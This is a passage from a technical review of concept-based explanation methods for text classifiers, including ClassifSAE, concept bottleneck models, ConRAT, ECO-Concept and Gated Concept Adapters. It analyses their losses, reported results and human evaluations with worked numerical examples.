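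But this percentage refers to tokens that belong to the concept, not to all texts. Goldberg and colleagues count a text as containing a concept if at least one token passes the threshold, so a concept active in few tokens can still be active in most texts. If each of the 100 tokens in a review had an independent 2% chance of activating a concept, the concept would be active in 87% of reviews. For the same reason, activation rates from autoencoders trained on single tokens aren't comparable with rates from methods that use one vector per review.

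Le Bail and colleagues set a separate activation threshold for each concept. They divide the concept's activations into two groups so that the values within each group are as similar as possible, and count the texts in the upper group as active. This allows common concepts to have high activation rates and rare ones to have low rates. However, the procedure always produces two groups, even if the activations have no natural gap.

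### Concepts that are never active

A concept can also be inactive on every text. This happens mostly in sparse autoencoders and similar models, where only a few of many concepts can be active at once and those that are never active stop being updated during training. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained a model with 32,768 concepts on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with up to 16 concepts active for each token. By the end of a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts had become inactive.

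They then added a term to the training loss that takes concepts that were inactive for the last million tokens and moves the nearest ones towards the current activations. This kept more than 90% of concepts active. On longer runs, it also improved measures of how well a description predicts a concept's activations and how many user attributes the concepts capture. Inactive concepts tended to have lower interpretability scores, so keeping them lowers the set's average quality. These results come from a general language model trained on web text, and fewer concepts may become inactive in a review classifier with only 20.

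A concept that is never active can't affect a prediction, so it mainly inflates the count. A set of 20 concepts with 8 inactive ones really has 12, and any average over all 20 is misleading. Le Bail and colleagues discard concepts whose average activation is close to zero before evaluating the rest.

A concept that is never active in a sample of reviews may only be rare, so deleting it from a review classifier requires some care. If a concept is inactive in 1,000 randomly chosen reviews, it could still be active in up to about 0.3% of all reviews, because at that rate a sample of 1,000 would contain no active review 5% of the time. A concept for food poisoning might be that rare and still determine the rating whenever it appears.

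### An autoencoder with a penalty on the activation rate

Le Bail and colleagues observed that some units in their sparse autoencoders were active on a very large share of texts and correlated with each other. They suggest this happens because the datasets are small and the autoencoder is trained on the same texts many times. Their method, ClassifSAE, therefore penalises concepts that are active too often.

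The method takes one vector per text from near the end of the classifier. An autoencoder with twice as many hidden units as the vector has entries reconstructs the vector from the ten most active units. A linear classifier is trained at the same time to reproduce the original model's predictions from only 20 of the hidden units. This pushes the information relevant to the label into those 20 units, which serve as the concepts.

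The penalty works on batches of B = 500 texts and has a target rate γ of 0.1. For each unit j, it leaves the T = γB = 50 strongest activations alone and adds up the size of the rest:

L_sparse = Σⱼ Σᵢ |zᵢⱼ|, summed over the texts i outside the top T for unit j

A unit active in 45 texts receives no penalty. A unit active in 60 texts is penalized for its 10 weakest activations, and one active in 490 texts, or 98% of them, is penalized for its 440 weakest. The total loss combines this penalty with the autoencoder's reconstruction error and the linear classifier's error.

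The comparison covers seven models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, on news topics, IMDB reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment. The baselines are ConceptSHAP, HI-Concept, an ordinary sparse autoencoder and independent component analysis (ICA), an older technique that splits activations into statistically independent components. All of them extract 20 concepts. The table gives averages over the four datasets for the smallest and largest models. "Changed" is the percentage of predictions that change when one concept is removed, counting only texts in which that concept is active. "Similarity" is how alike the texts that activate the same concept are, measured with a separate sentence encoder and standardised within each dataset.

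| Method | BERT: activation rate | BERT: changed | BERT: similarity | Llama: activation rate | Llama: changed | Llama: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 100% | 2.5% | 0.01 | 100% | 3.7% | 0.04 |
| ConceptSHAP | 37.6% | 6.6% | 0.25 | 25.1% | 2.4% | 0.39 |
| HI-Concept | 39.2% | 29.7% | 0.18 | 61.3% | 7.3% | 0.10 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 20.4% | 2.0% | 0.31 | 41.9% | 16.0% | 0.07 |
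| ClassifSAE | 9.5% | 9.9% | 0.45 | 10.1% | 17.6% | 0.37 |

(ICA's rate is 100% by construction, since its activations are never exactly zero.)

The penalty brings the rates close to the 10% target. ClassifSAE also does well on the other two measures, though HI-Concept changes far more of BERT's predictions and ConceptSHAP has a slightly higher similarity for Llama. In a separate test on Pythia-1B and news articles, Le Bail and colleagues switched the two additions on and off. The penalty mainly improved similarity, and the linear classifier mainly increased the effect of removing a concept.

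Counting only the texts in which a concept is active matters for this comparison because an average over all texts favours concepts that are active often. If a concept is active in 2% of texts and removing it changes the prediction in half of them, its effect is 50% by the narrower count but only 1% averaged over all texts. The narrower count doesn't remove the problem with constants. On IMDB, removing one HI-Concept concept from GPT-J changed 59.3% of predictions on average, and the concepts were active in 73.9% of reviews. These concepts may carry general sentiment, or removing them may just shift every score. Replacing each activation with its average instead of zero would help to distinguish these possibilities.

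The results on film reviews are also weaker than the averages suggest. Le Bail and colleagues write that ClassifSAE has higher similarity scores for every combination of model and dataset, but in their own IMDB results it scores highest for only four of the seven models, and never by more than about 0.002. Before standardisation, the IMDB scores of all five methods lie between 0.29 and 0.31, even though their activation rates range from 7% to 100%. On news articles, ClassifSAE scores 0.14 to 0.16 and ICA only about 0.06.

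One explanation is that the encoder compares whole texts, and IMDB reviews average 234 words. Two reviews that praise the acting in a western and a romance may have little else in common, so the score could stay low even for a good concept about acting. News topics are much easier to recognise from the whole text. The other possibility is that the concepts really are no more coherent on IMDB, and we can't tell from the similarity scores which explanation is right.

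A cap on the activation rate also doesn't guarantee distinct concepts. Half of the IMDB reviews are favourable, so if each concept is active on at most 10% of reviews, covering all the favourable ones takes at least five concepts. Ideally these would separate praise of the acting from praise of the plot, but the penalty would be just as low if the autoencoder divided general approval by genre, length or the reviewer's enthusiasm. If two such concepts are each active on 10% of reviews and never on the same one, their on-off values have a correlation of −0.11, so the correlation would not show that both follow general approval.

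The same cap rules out some legitimate concepts. Since most restaurant reviews express an opinion on the food, a single food-topic concept would be active far more than 10% of the time. The penalty would push the autoencoder to split it or leave it inactive in most reviews where it applies.

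## Training classifiers to use distinct concepts

The methods described so far mostly extract concepts from an existing classifier. Other classifiers are built to predict the label only through their concepts. An analyst then knows that the classifier uses its concepts, but whether the "good food" concept tracks opinions about the food still depends on the training objective. Training with aspect labels directly rewards concepts for tracking their aspects. Without these labels, training can reward concepts for differing from one another, but they can differ in ways unrelated to aspects.

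### Concepts learned from aspect labels

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts the concepts as ĉ = g(x) and the label as ŷ = f(ĉ), where f is usually a single linear layer. For CEBaB, ĉ would hold the predicted opinions of food, service, ambiance and noise.

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe three ways to train such a model. Joint training fits g and f together by minimising

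L = L_label + λL_concept

Sequential training fits g to the concept labels, freezes it, and then fits f to g's outputs. Independent training fits f to the true concept values instead. According to Moreau and colleagues, joint training gives the best label accuracy and independent training the best concept accuracy, while sequential training combines the drawbacks of both.

Joint training can pull a concept away from its label. Suppose a diner's rating is F + P, where P is approval of the price, which has no label and is unrelated to F. The model has one concept, "food", with activation a = F + kP, and uses it directly as the predicted rating. If F and P each have a variance of 1 and both losses are squared errors, the average loss is

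(1 − k)² + λk²

and the best k is 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the value in the first model of Moreau and colleagues, the "food" concept responds half as strongly to the price as to the food. With λ = 9 it responds a tenth as strongly. Someone who corrects the concept to the true opinion of the food also deletes what it held about the price, so the correction can make the predicted rating worse.

Fitting g to the concept labels alone removes this incentive, but g can still mix opinions about different aspects when the text is unclear. If a review from the artificial population doesn't reveal what the diner thought of the food, the guess with the lowest squared error is 0.6 × S. Training on Beer encourages such guesses, because reviewers rate aspects they don't write about. CEBaB's "unknown" label lets a model learn that a review doesn't discuss an aspect.

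Sun and colleagues compared two CBMs with an ordinary RoBERTa classifier and with their own model, ECO-Concept, which uses no aspect labels. SparseCBM, a CBM variant, gives each concept its own small part of the network. The figures are label accuracies.

| Classifier | Aspect labels in training | CEBaB | Beer | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | no | 0.682 | 0.882 | 0.981 |
| CBM | yes | 0.669 | 0.883 | 0.979 |
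| SparseCBM | yes | 0.644 | 0.883 | 0.981 |
| ECO-Concept | no | 0.697 | 0.885 | 0.981 |

The CBM scores 1.3 percentage points lower than RoBERTa on CEBaB, although its F1 is slightly higher (0.802 against 0.797). Some loss is unsurprising, since the four opinions don't cover price or the visit as a whole. On Beer and Hotel, the bottleneck reduces performance by almost nothing. But this comparison measures only label prediction, and a CBM whose concepts had picked up general sentiment could match RoBERTa just as well.

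### A penalty for leakage, or a second path

Moreau and colleagues built their model on CLIP, which encodes both images and text, and it can also run on text alone. Their first version, trained jointly on illustrated news articles, had an accuracy of 98.1%, compared with 98.5% for CLIP without a bottleneck. Concepts that it predicted poorly leaked more about the label. Concepts that leaked about the label also tended to leak about each other, so Moreau and colleagues penalise only the leakage about the label:

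L_leak = [(Î(ĉᵢ; y) − Î(cᵢ; y)) / H(y)]²

This is the concepts-task leakage of the earlier section, squared instead of cut off at zero. Squaring also penalises a predicted concept that contains less about the label than the true one. The estimate Î is

Î(ĉ; y) = (1/N) Σ log [p̂(ĉₙ | yₙ) / p̂(ĉₙ)]

where each p̂ is a smooth curve made by adding up a small bell curve around every other example in the batch. Smoothing gives the loss a gradient, which counting examples in bins would not.

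In the artificial population, a "food" concept that equals (F + S)/2 has an exact penalty of 0.22, and a pure food concept has none. The concept 0.9F + 0.1S would also have a penalty of 0.22, because its exact value reveals both opinions. Smoothing should reduce the penalty for this second concept, because with 500 reviews the bell curves have a standard deviation of about 0.29, which blurs the difference between activations of 1 and 0.8. The penalty doesn't detect whether the model has swapped food and service, so L_concept is still needed to tie each concept to its name.

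That makes the concept labels crucial, and no person supplied them here. Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed the concepts, and a sentence encoder scored each text by its similarity to them. Similarity may work for news topics, but "the food was awful" could score high for "good food". A review classifier would then have a concept called "good food" that tracks whether a review discusses food rather than whether it praises it.

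Another remedy gives the missing information its own route to the label. Moreau and colleagues describe CT-CBM, a text model with a residual connection that runs beside the concepts during training and is removed afterwards. In the price example, the residual can carry P, so k can fall to 0 without any loss of accuracy during training. Removing the residual then removes the model's information about price, but leaves a food concept that is free of it. CT-CBM also keeps only the concepts it can detect reliably, which leaves a much smaller set of concepts.

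The residual could also carry F, and the label predictor could then make little use of the food concept. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* keeps a side path permanently but regularises it so that predictions rely more on the concepts. It also lets the designer choose which concepts can influence which labels. Its examples are images of clothing, birds and faces. In a classifier of overall ratings, every aspect should influence the label, so blocking connections would help less.

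### One excerpt for each concept

ConRAT, the 2021 model by Antognini and Faltings, needs only the overall label. It has three parts. A generator reads the whole review and chooses, for each of K concepts, one run of ℓ consecutive words. A selector decides whether each concept is present (sₖ = 1) or absent (sₖ = 0). A predictor reads each excerpt separately, turns it into scores Pₖ for the labels, and combines them:

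p(y) = softmax(Σ αₖ sₖ Pₖ)

The weight αₖ is how much concept k counts in general.

Two losses keep the excerpts apart. If M is a matrix with one row per concept and a 1 for every selected word, the overlap loss is

L_overlap = ‖MMᵀ − ℓI‖²

Two 10-word excerpts that share four words have a loss of 4² + 4² = 32, and excerpts that share none have a loss of 0. This loss prevents several concepts from selecting the same words, but excerpts with no words in common can still express the same sentiment. For example, "a fantastic beer" and "I would drink this again" both express general approval. The diversity loss, which is the average cosine similarity between the excerpts' internal representations, discourages such repetition. Training adds each loss to the prediction error with a weight of 0.05.

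Aspects do not appear in either loss. Both losses compare excerpts within one review, so neither requires concept 3 to concern aroma in every review. The format of beer reviews may provide that consistency instead. One review that Antognini and Faltings print has headings for appearance, smell, taste, mouthfeel and drinkability, in that order, so a model that spreads its excerpts out will select text about different aspects. Restaurant reviews rarely have such headings, so good alignment on Beer may not carry over to them.

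The selector lets ConRAT ignore an aspect that a review doesn't discuss. With five concepts and 10-word excerpts, forcing every concept to be present left label accuracy unchanged at about 90% but lowered the average F1 against human-marked passages from 26.9% to 21.4%. Since the selector also learns from the overall label, it could switch off an excerpt because it doesn't help predict that label, even though the reviewer discusses the aspect.

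After training, pruning keeps the concepts whose excerpts overlap least with the others on held-out reviews. Some overlap is unavoidable with many concepts, since 20 excerpts of 20 words total 400 words and the average beer review has 184. Pruning identifies duplicates by position, so a concept that always selects the closing verdict would survive if the other concepts selected different parts of the review.

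One advantage of ConRAT for separating opinions is that its predictor sees only the excerpt. A complaint about the service elsewhere in the review can therefore change the score of a food excerpt only by changing which words the generator picks. But the generator reads the whole review and could pick words that signal the complaint, much as the network in an earlier section selected a full stop to signal a favourable rating. Antognini and Faltings acknowledge that nothing in their design prevents it from using spurious correlations.

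### Concepts that compete for words

Sun and colleagues assign individual words to concepts instead of fixed-length excerpts. ECO-Concept has 20 trainable vectors, called slots. For each word or piece of a word, RoBERTa computes a vector, and the model compares it with every slot:

A = φ((W_q C)(W_k X)ᵀ / √D)

X holds the D-dimensional vectors of the words, C holds the slots, and W_q and W_k are trained matrices. φ is a sparse softmax across the slots, so it divides each word among a few slots. If "delicious" goes 70% to one concept, only 30% remains for the others. A concept's activation is the sum of its shares of all the words, tₘ = Σ Aₘₗ, and a linear layer predicts the label from these activations.

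Competition alone doesn't rule out copies. Two identical slots get identical scores and simply split every word equally. Two further losses therefore act on the average features uₘ of the words that concept m attracts, using the k texts in a batch that activate it most:

L_con = (1/M) Σₘ Σ ‖uₘ − u′ₘ‖² / (k(k − 1))

L_dist = −Σ ‖ūₘ − ūₘ′‖² / (k(k − 1))

Here M is the number of concepts. The consistency loss compares the features of one concept in different texts and prevents it from collecting unrelated passages. The distinctiveness loss compares the averages of different concepts and pushes them apart. (The published weight for L_dist is −0.01, which with the minus sign in the formula would pull concepts together. One of the two signs is presumably a misprint, because the term had the intended effect.)

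These losses may favour aspect-specific concepts or general sentiment, depending on how RoBERTa represents the passages. Suppose each passage praises or criticises either the food or the service, and has features (food, service, polarity). Praise of the food is then (1, 0, p), and criticism of the service is (0, 1, −p). With two concepts, the model could divide these four kinds of passage by aspect or by polarity.

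| Size of polarity, p | Division | Squared distance within a concept | Squared distance between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | by aspect | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | by polarity | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | by aspect | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | by polarity | 2 | 1 |

"Within" compares the two kinds of passage that share a concept. When polarity is large, both losses are lower with one concept for praise and one for complaints. Training a classifier on overall ratings encourages large polarity, and the label loss is also lower with this division. With four concepts, each kind of passage could have its own, and the distance within every concept would be zero. Using more concepts therefore allows aspect-sentiment concepts but does not require them.

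As in COCKATIEL, the activations can't be negative, so praise and criticism of the food need separate concepts. Even these may not be specific to food, because RoBERTa computes each word's vector from the whole review. The share of "delicious" assigned to "good food" may therefore depend on what the diner wrote about the waiter. ConRAT's predictor receives text about the waiter only if the excerpt includes it.

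Sun and colleagues tested the two losses by removing each in turn. The table gives the shares of clear and distinct concepts, as in the previous section.

| Dataset | All losses: clear | All losses: distinct | No distinctiveness loss: clear | No distinctiveness loss: distinct | No consistency loss: clear | No consistency loss: distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
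| Beer | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Hotel | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| IMDB | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

On CEBaB, removing the distinctiveness loss cuts the number of distinct concepts from 12 to 6 but the number of clear concepts only from 11 to 10, so at least four of the ten clear concepts must repeat another. Label accuracy barely changes (0.704 and 0.699), which suggests that training on the label alone does little to discourage repetition. On IMDB, removing the consistency loss reduces distinctness more than removing the distinctiveness loss does, apparently because fewer concepts have a clear meaning to compare.

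### Feedback from a language model

ECO-Concept then goes through a second stage of training, which rewards concepts that a language model can describe. GPT-4o sees the ten strongest examples of a concept and summarises it in at most ten words, or reports that it found no relation. GPT-4o-mini receives the summary and marks the matching words in further examples. The new loss compares these marks, S, with the words that the concept attracted:

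L_com = (1/M) Σₘ βₘ × average of ‖Aₘ − Sₘ‖²

The weight βₘ is the concept's importance, so the loss gives more weight to more influential concepts. If GPT-4o finds no meaning, the target marks are all zero, which suppresses the concept. The cycle repeats until the summaries stop changing, which took at most three rounds.

This loss trains a concept to fit its name. Suppose a general-sentiment concept has a value of 0.8 for both "delicious" and "friendly", and GPT-4o names it "good food". GPT-4o-mini marks "delicious" 1 and "friendly" 0, so the squared error is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. Training then lowers the value for "friendly", which could make the wrong name right. But if GPT-4o names the concept "positive words", both marks are 1, the error is only 0.08, and the concept stays general. The paper's method diagram includes "Overall Enjoyment" among its sample summaries, next to "Good Soundtrack",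 so an easily described overall judgment satisfies the loss as well as an aspect does.

With this stage included, ECO-Concept's shares of clear and distinct concepts were, respectively, 0.60 and 0.60 on CEBaB, 0.85 and 0.75 on Beer, 0.75 and 0.70 on Hotel, and 0.65 and 0.65 on IMDB. All eight figures are higher than those of COCKATIEL, ConceptSHAP and ProtoTEx, but the comparison favours ECO-Concept because it was trained on feedback from GPT-4o, the same model that summarised the concepts for the evaluation. Comparing the discovered concepts with the aspect labels in CEBaB, Beer and Hotel would have been a more independent test, but Sun and colleagues didn't do this.

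ECO-Concept's concepts have specific-looking names in one printed example, a review that calls a golden beer decent to look at but "sickeningly sweet". Sun and colleagues list ECO-Concept's top three concepts as "Excessive sweetness", "Unpleasant taste" and "Clear beer color". COCKATIEL's are "Positive sentiment phrases", "Sweet and malty flavors" and one with no identifiable meaning. But the remark about sweetness could activate both of ECO-Concept's first two concepts, and it's unclear from the names whether "Unpleasant taste" would also respond to a complaint about the aroma.

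### Gates and decorrelated concepts

*Gated Concept Adapters* (GCA for short) reads concepts from several layers of the network instead of one. A small module at each chosen layer turns a word's activations h into a list of concept values, and a gate then scales each value by a number between 0 and 1:

c_raw = W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

g = σ((W_g c_raw + b_g) / τ)

c = g ⊙ c_raw

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a lower temperature τ pushes the gates closer to 0 or 1. The model combines the words of a text into one set of concept values per layer, weights the layers separately for each label, and predicts from the result. Since c can be negative, a single concept could represent both praise and criticism of an aspect.

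Up to six terms join the label loss, and each addresses a particular failure.

| Term | What it penalises | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| L₁ | the average size of the activations | many weakly active concepts |
| L_excl | the entropy of each concept's share of the total activation in a text | evidence spread thinly over many concepts |
| L_gate | the average value of the gates | gates that stay open for every word |
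| L_orth | squared correlations between concepts | several concepts that duplicate one cue |
| L_intra | the distance between words with the same dominant concept | one concept that responds to unrelated passages |
| L_use | similar patterns of use across texts or labels | reliance on the same few concepts everywhere |

The decorrelation term, for D concepts with correlations R, is

L_orth = Σ R²ᵤᵥ / (D(D − 1)), summed over all pairs u ≠ v

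It would treat ideal aspect concepts for reviews as partly redundant, because diners' opinions of different aspects correlate. The table compares three pairs of concepts in the artificial population.

| Concepts | Correlation | L_orth | L_excl |
|---|---|---|---|
| F and S | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| (F + S)/2 and (F − S)/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (F + S)/2, twice | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |

The decorrelation term penalises copies most, as intended. But both terms penalise separate concepts for food and service more than they penalise a general sentiment concept paired with one for "better food than service". The entropy penalty is lower for that pair because exactly one of the two concepts is active in every review. Training on the overall label would not counteract this, since general sentiment, (F + S)/2, predicts that label perfectly. L_use could cause a different problem because it ignores the sign of an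 activation. A signed food concept therefore counts as equally active in favourable and unfavourable reviews, and one version of the term penalises labels for sharing concepts in this way.

The experiments covered emotions, toxicity, news topics and missing verbs, so it is unknown whether real reviews would produce these effects. To check that the classifier relies on its concepts, the ten that most support a label are set to zero, and the drop in the label's probability is compared with the drop after removing ten at random. The "gap" in the table is the difference between these drops. "Label loss only" is the same kind of architecture without the extra terms, and HI-Concept is the earlier method that favours concepts whose removal changes the prediction.

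| Data | Model | Average correlation between concepts (absolute) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | label loss only | 0.244 | 0.368 |
| Emotions | GCA | 0.178 | 0.282 |
| News topics | label loss only | 0.453 | 0.049 |
| News topics | GCA | 0.204 | 0.395 |
| News topics | HI-Concept | 0.671 | 0.830 |

The extra terms reduce correlation on both datasets, but the gap grows on one and shrinks on the other. HI-Concept has the largest gap and the most redundant concepts. Its ten strongest concepts carry 99.8% of the total activation, so removing them removes nearly every active concept, including any duplicates. A large gap is therefore evidence that the classifier uses the concepts as a group, not that they are distinct. Random removal is also a weak baseline when many of a model's concepts hardly matter. The paper warns that a large gap doesn't prove that a concept has a clean meaning.

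On the emotion data, the added structure lowered macro-F1, the average F1 over the labels, from 0.523 for ordinary RoBERTa to 0.459. Training RoBERTa on the task first, then freezing it and adding the concepts, gave 0.509. For toxicity, GCA used ModernBERT, a more recent encoder, and F1 on the main label was 0.708 with concepts and 0.716 without them.

A further toxicity experiment is closer to what reviews would need. It froze the rest of the model and trained a new set of gates on the concepts to keep the original predictions while responding less when an edit replaced one social group with another. The average change in the toxicity score after such edits fell from 0.448 to 0.236, and F1 fell by about 0.01. CEBaB's edit pairs could be used in a similar way, with a loss that penalises a food concept for changing when only the service changes. This would train the concept to represent food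 rather than just to differ from other concepts.

### Finding the odd example out

Sun and colleagues also asked people to judge the concepts. In one test, participants saw four examples with highlighted words, three from one concept and one from another, and had to pick the one from the other concept. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Method | CEBaB | Beer | Hotel | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
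| ProtoTEx | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.483 | 0.683 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.550 | 0.483 | 0.483 | 0.633 |
| COCKATIEL | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| ECO-Concept | 0.767 | 0.750 | 0.767 | 0.900 |

ECO-Concept also scored highest on the three datasets without customer reviews. Three people answered each question, so if there was one question per concept, each score would be based on 60 answers. ECO-Concept's lead over COCKATIEL on CEBaB would then be only six answers. That is weak evidence on its own, but the order was the same on seven datasets, which is better evidence.

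The intruder test measures whether a concept's examples have something in common, and shared approval is enough to pass it. If three examples praise a restaurant and the fourth complains about one, readers can easily spot the intruder even if the concept follows general sentiment. COCKATIEL's results are consistent with readers using sentiment in this way. Among the review datasets, people found its intruders most easily on IMDB. That was also where GPT-4o found a clear meaning in the smallest share of COCKATIEL's concepts (0.35), and where its leading concepts in the original study were mostly verdicts on the whole film.

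The test would be more informative if the intruders had the same polarity as the other passages. Three passages from a true "good food" concept would all praise the food, so praise of the service would stand out. For a general-sentiment concept, praise of the service would fit in.

### Predicting the classifier's output

The second test measured whether explanations help people predict the classifier's output, which researchers call forward simulatability. Participants first labelled 20 beer reviews without help. They then saw one method's explanation for each review, including how much each concept contributed to each label, and predicted the classifier's output. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The table also shows the share of clear concepts from the GPT-4o evaluation.

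| Explanation | Clear concepts on Beer | Correct predictions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.808 | 4.52 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.35 | 0.833 | 4.22 |
| ProtoTEx | 0.20 | 0.950 | 4.28 |
| COCKATIEL | 0.55 | 0.967 | 4.13 |
| ECO-Concept | 0.85 | 0.983 | 4.45 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that their explanations improve people's understanding of the model. But with three answers for each of 20 reviews, ECO-Concept beat COCKATIEL by only one answer, 59 out of 60 to 58. ProtoTEx helped almost as much, although only four of its 20 concepts had a clear meaning, so people evidently didn't need to understand the concepts to do well.

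The selection of reviews helps explain this. Sun and colleagues chose samples on which each classifier was right 80% to 90% of the time, so a person who read every review correctly would still mispredict the classifier's output 10% to 20% of the time. To score above 0.95, participants also had to anticipate the classifier's mistakes, which the displayed contributions revealed. If most contributions point to "negative", a reader can answer "negative" without looking at the names.

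An explanation that consisted only of "overall sentiment: unfavourable" would do even better, because it would always reveal the answer, but it would not show whether the classifier had reacted to the taste, the aroma or a general verdict. A simple control would be to replace the concept names with "concept 1" and "concept 2". If accuracy stayed the same, the names had not contributed to it.

Leakage-adjusted simulatability is a more formal correction, where "leakage" means that the explanation alone reveals the output. A reader, or a model standing in for one, first tries to predict the output from the explanation without the text. The method then divides the cases into two groups by whether this prediction was correct. Each group's gain is its accuracy with text and explanation minus its accuracy with text alone, and the adjusted score is the average of the two gains.

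Suppose the explanation reveals the output in 90 of 100 reviews. Accuracy rises from 80% to 100% in those 90 and stays at 80% in the other ten. The ordinary gain is 18 percentage points, while the adjusted gain is the average of the two groups' gains, (20 + 0)/2 = 10 points. The adjustment reduces the gain that comes from revealing the output but doesn't remove it. If a sentiment concept reveals the output in every review, the second group is empty and the adjusted gain can't be calculated.

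Asking people to predict the effect of an edit does not reveal the answer to them. For the classifier with the score 0.9F + 0.1S, editing a review that praised everything so that it criticises the food lowers the score from 1 to −0.8. Participants who had learned from earlier explanations that the classifier relies mainly on opinions of the food would predict a negative label. Those who had learned only that it follows general sentiment would expect a score near zero.
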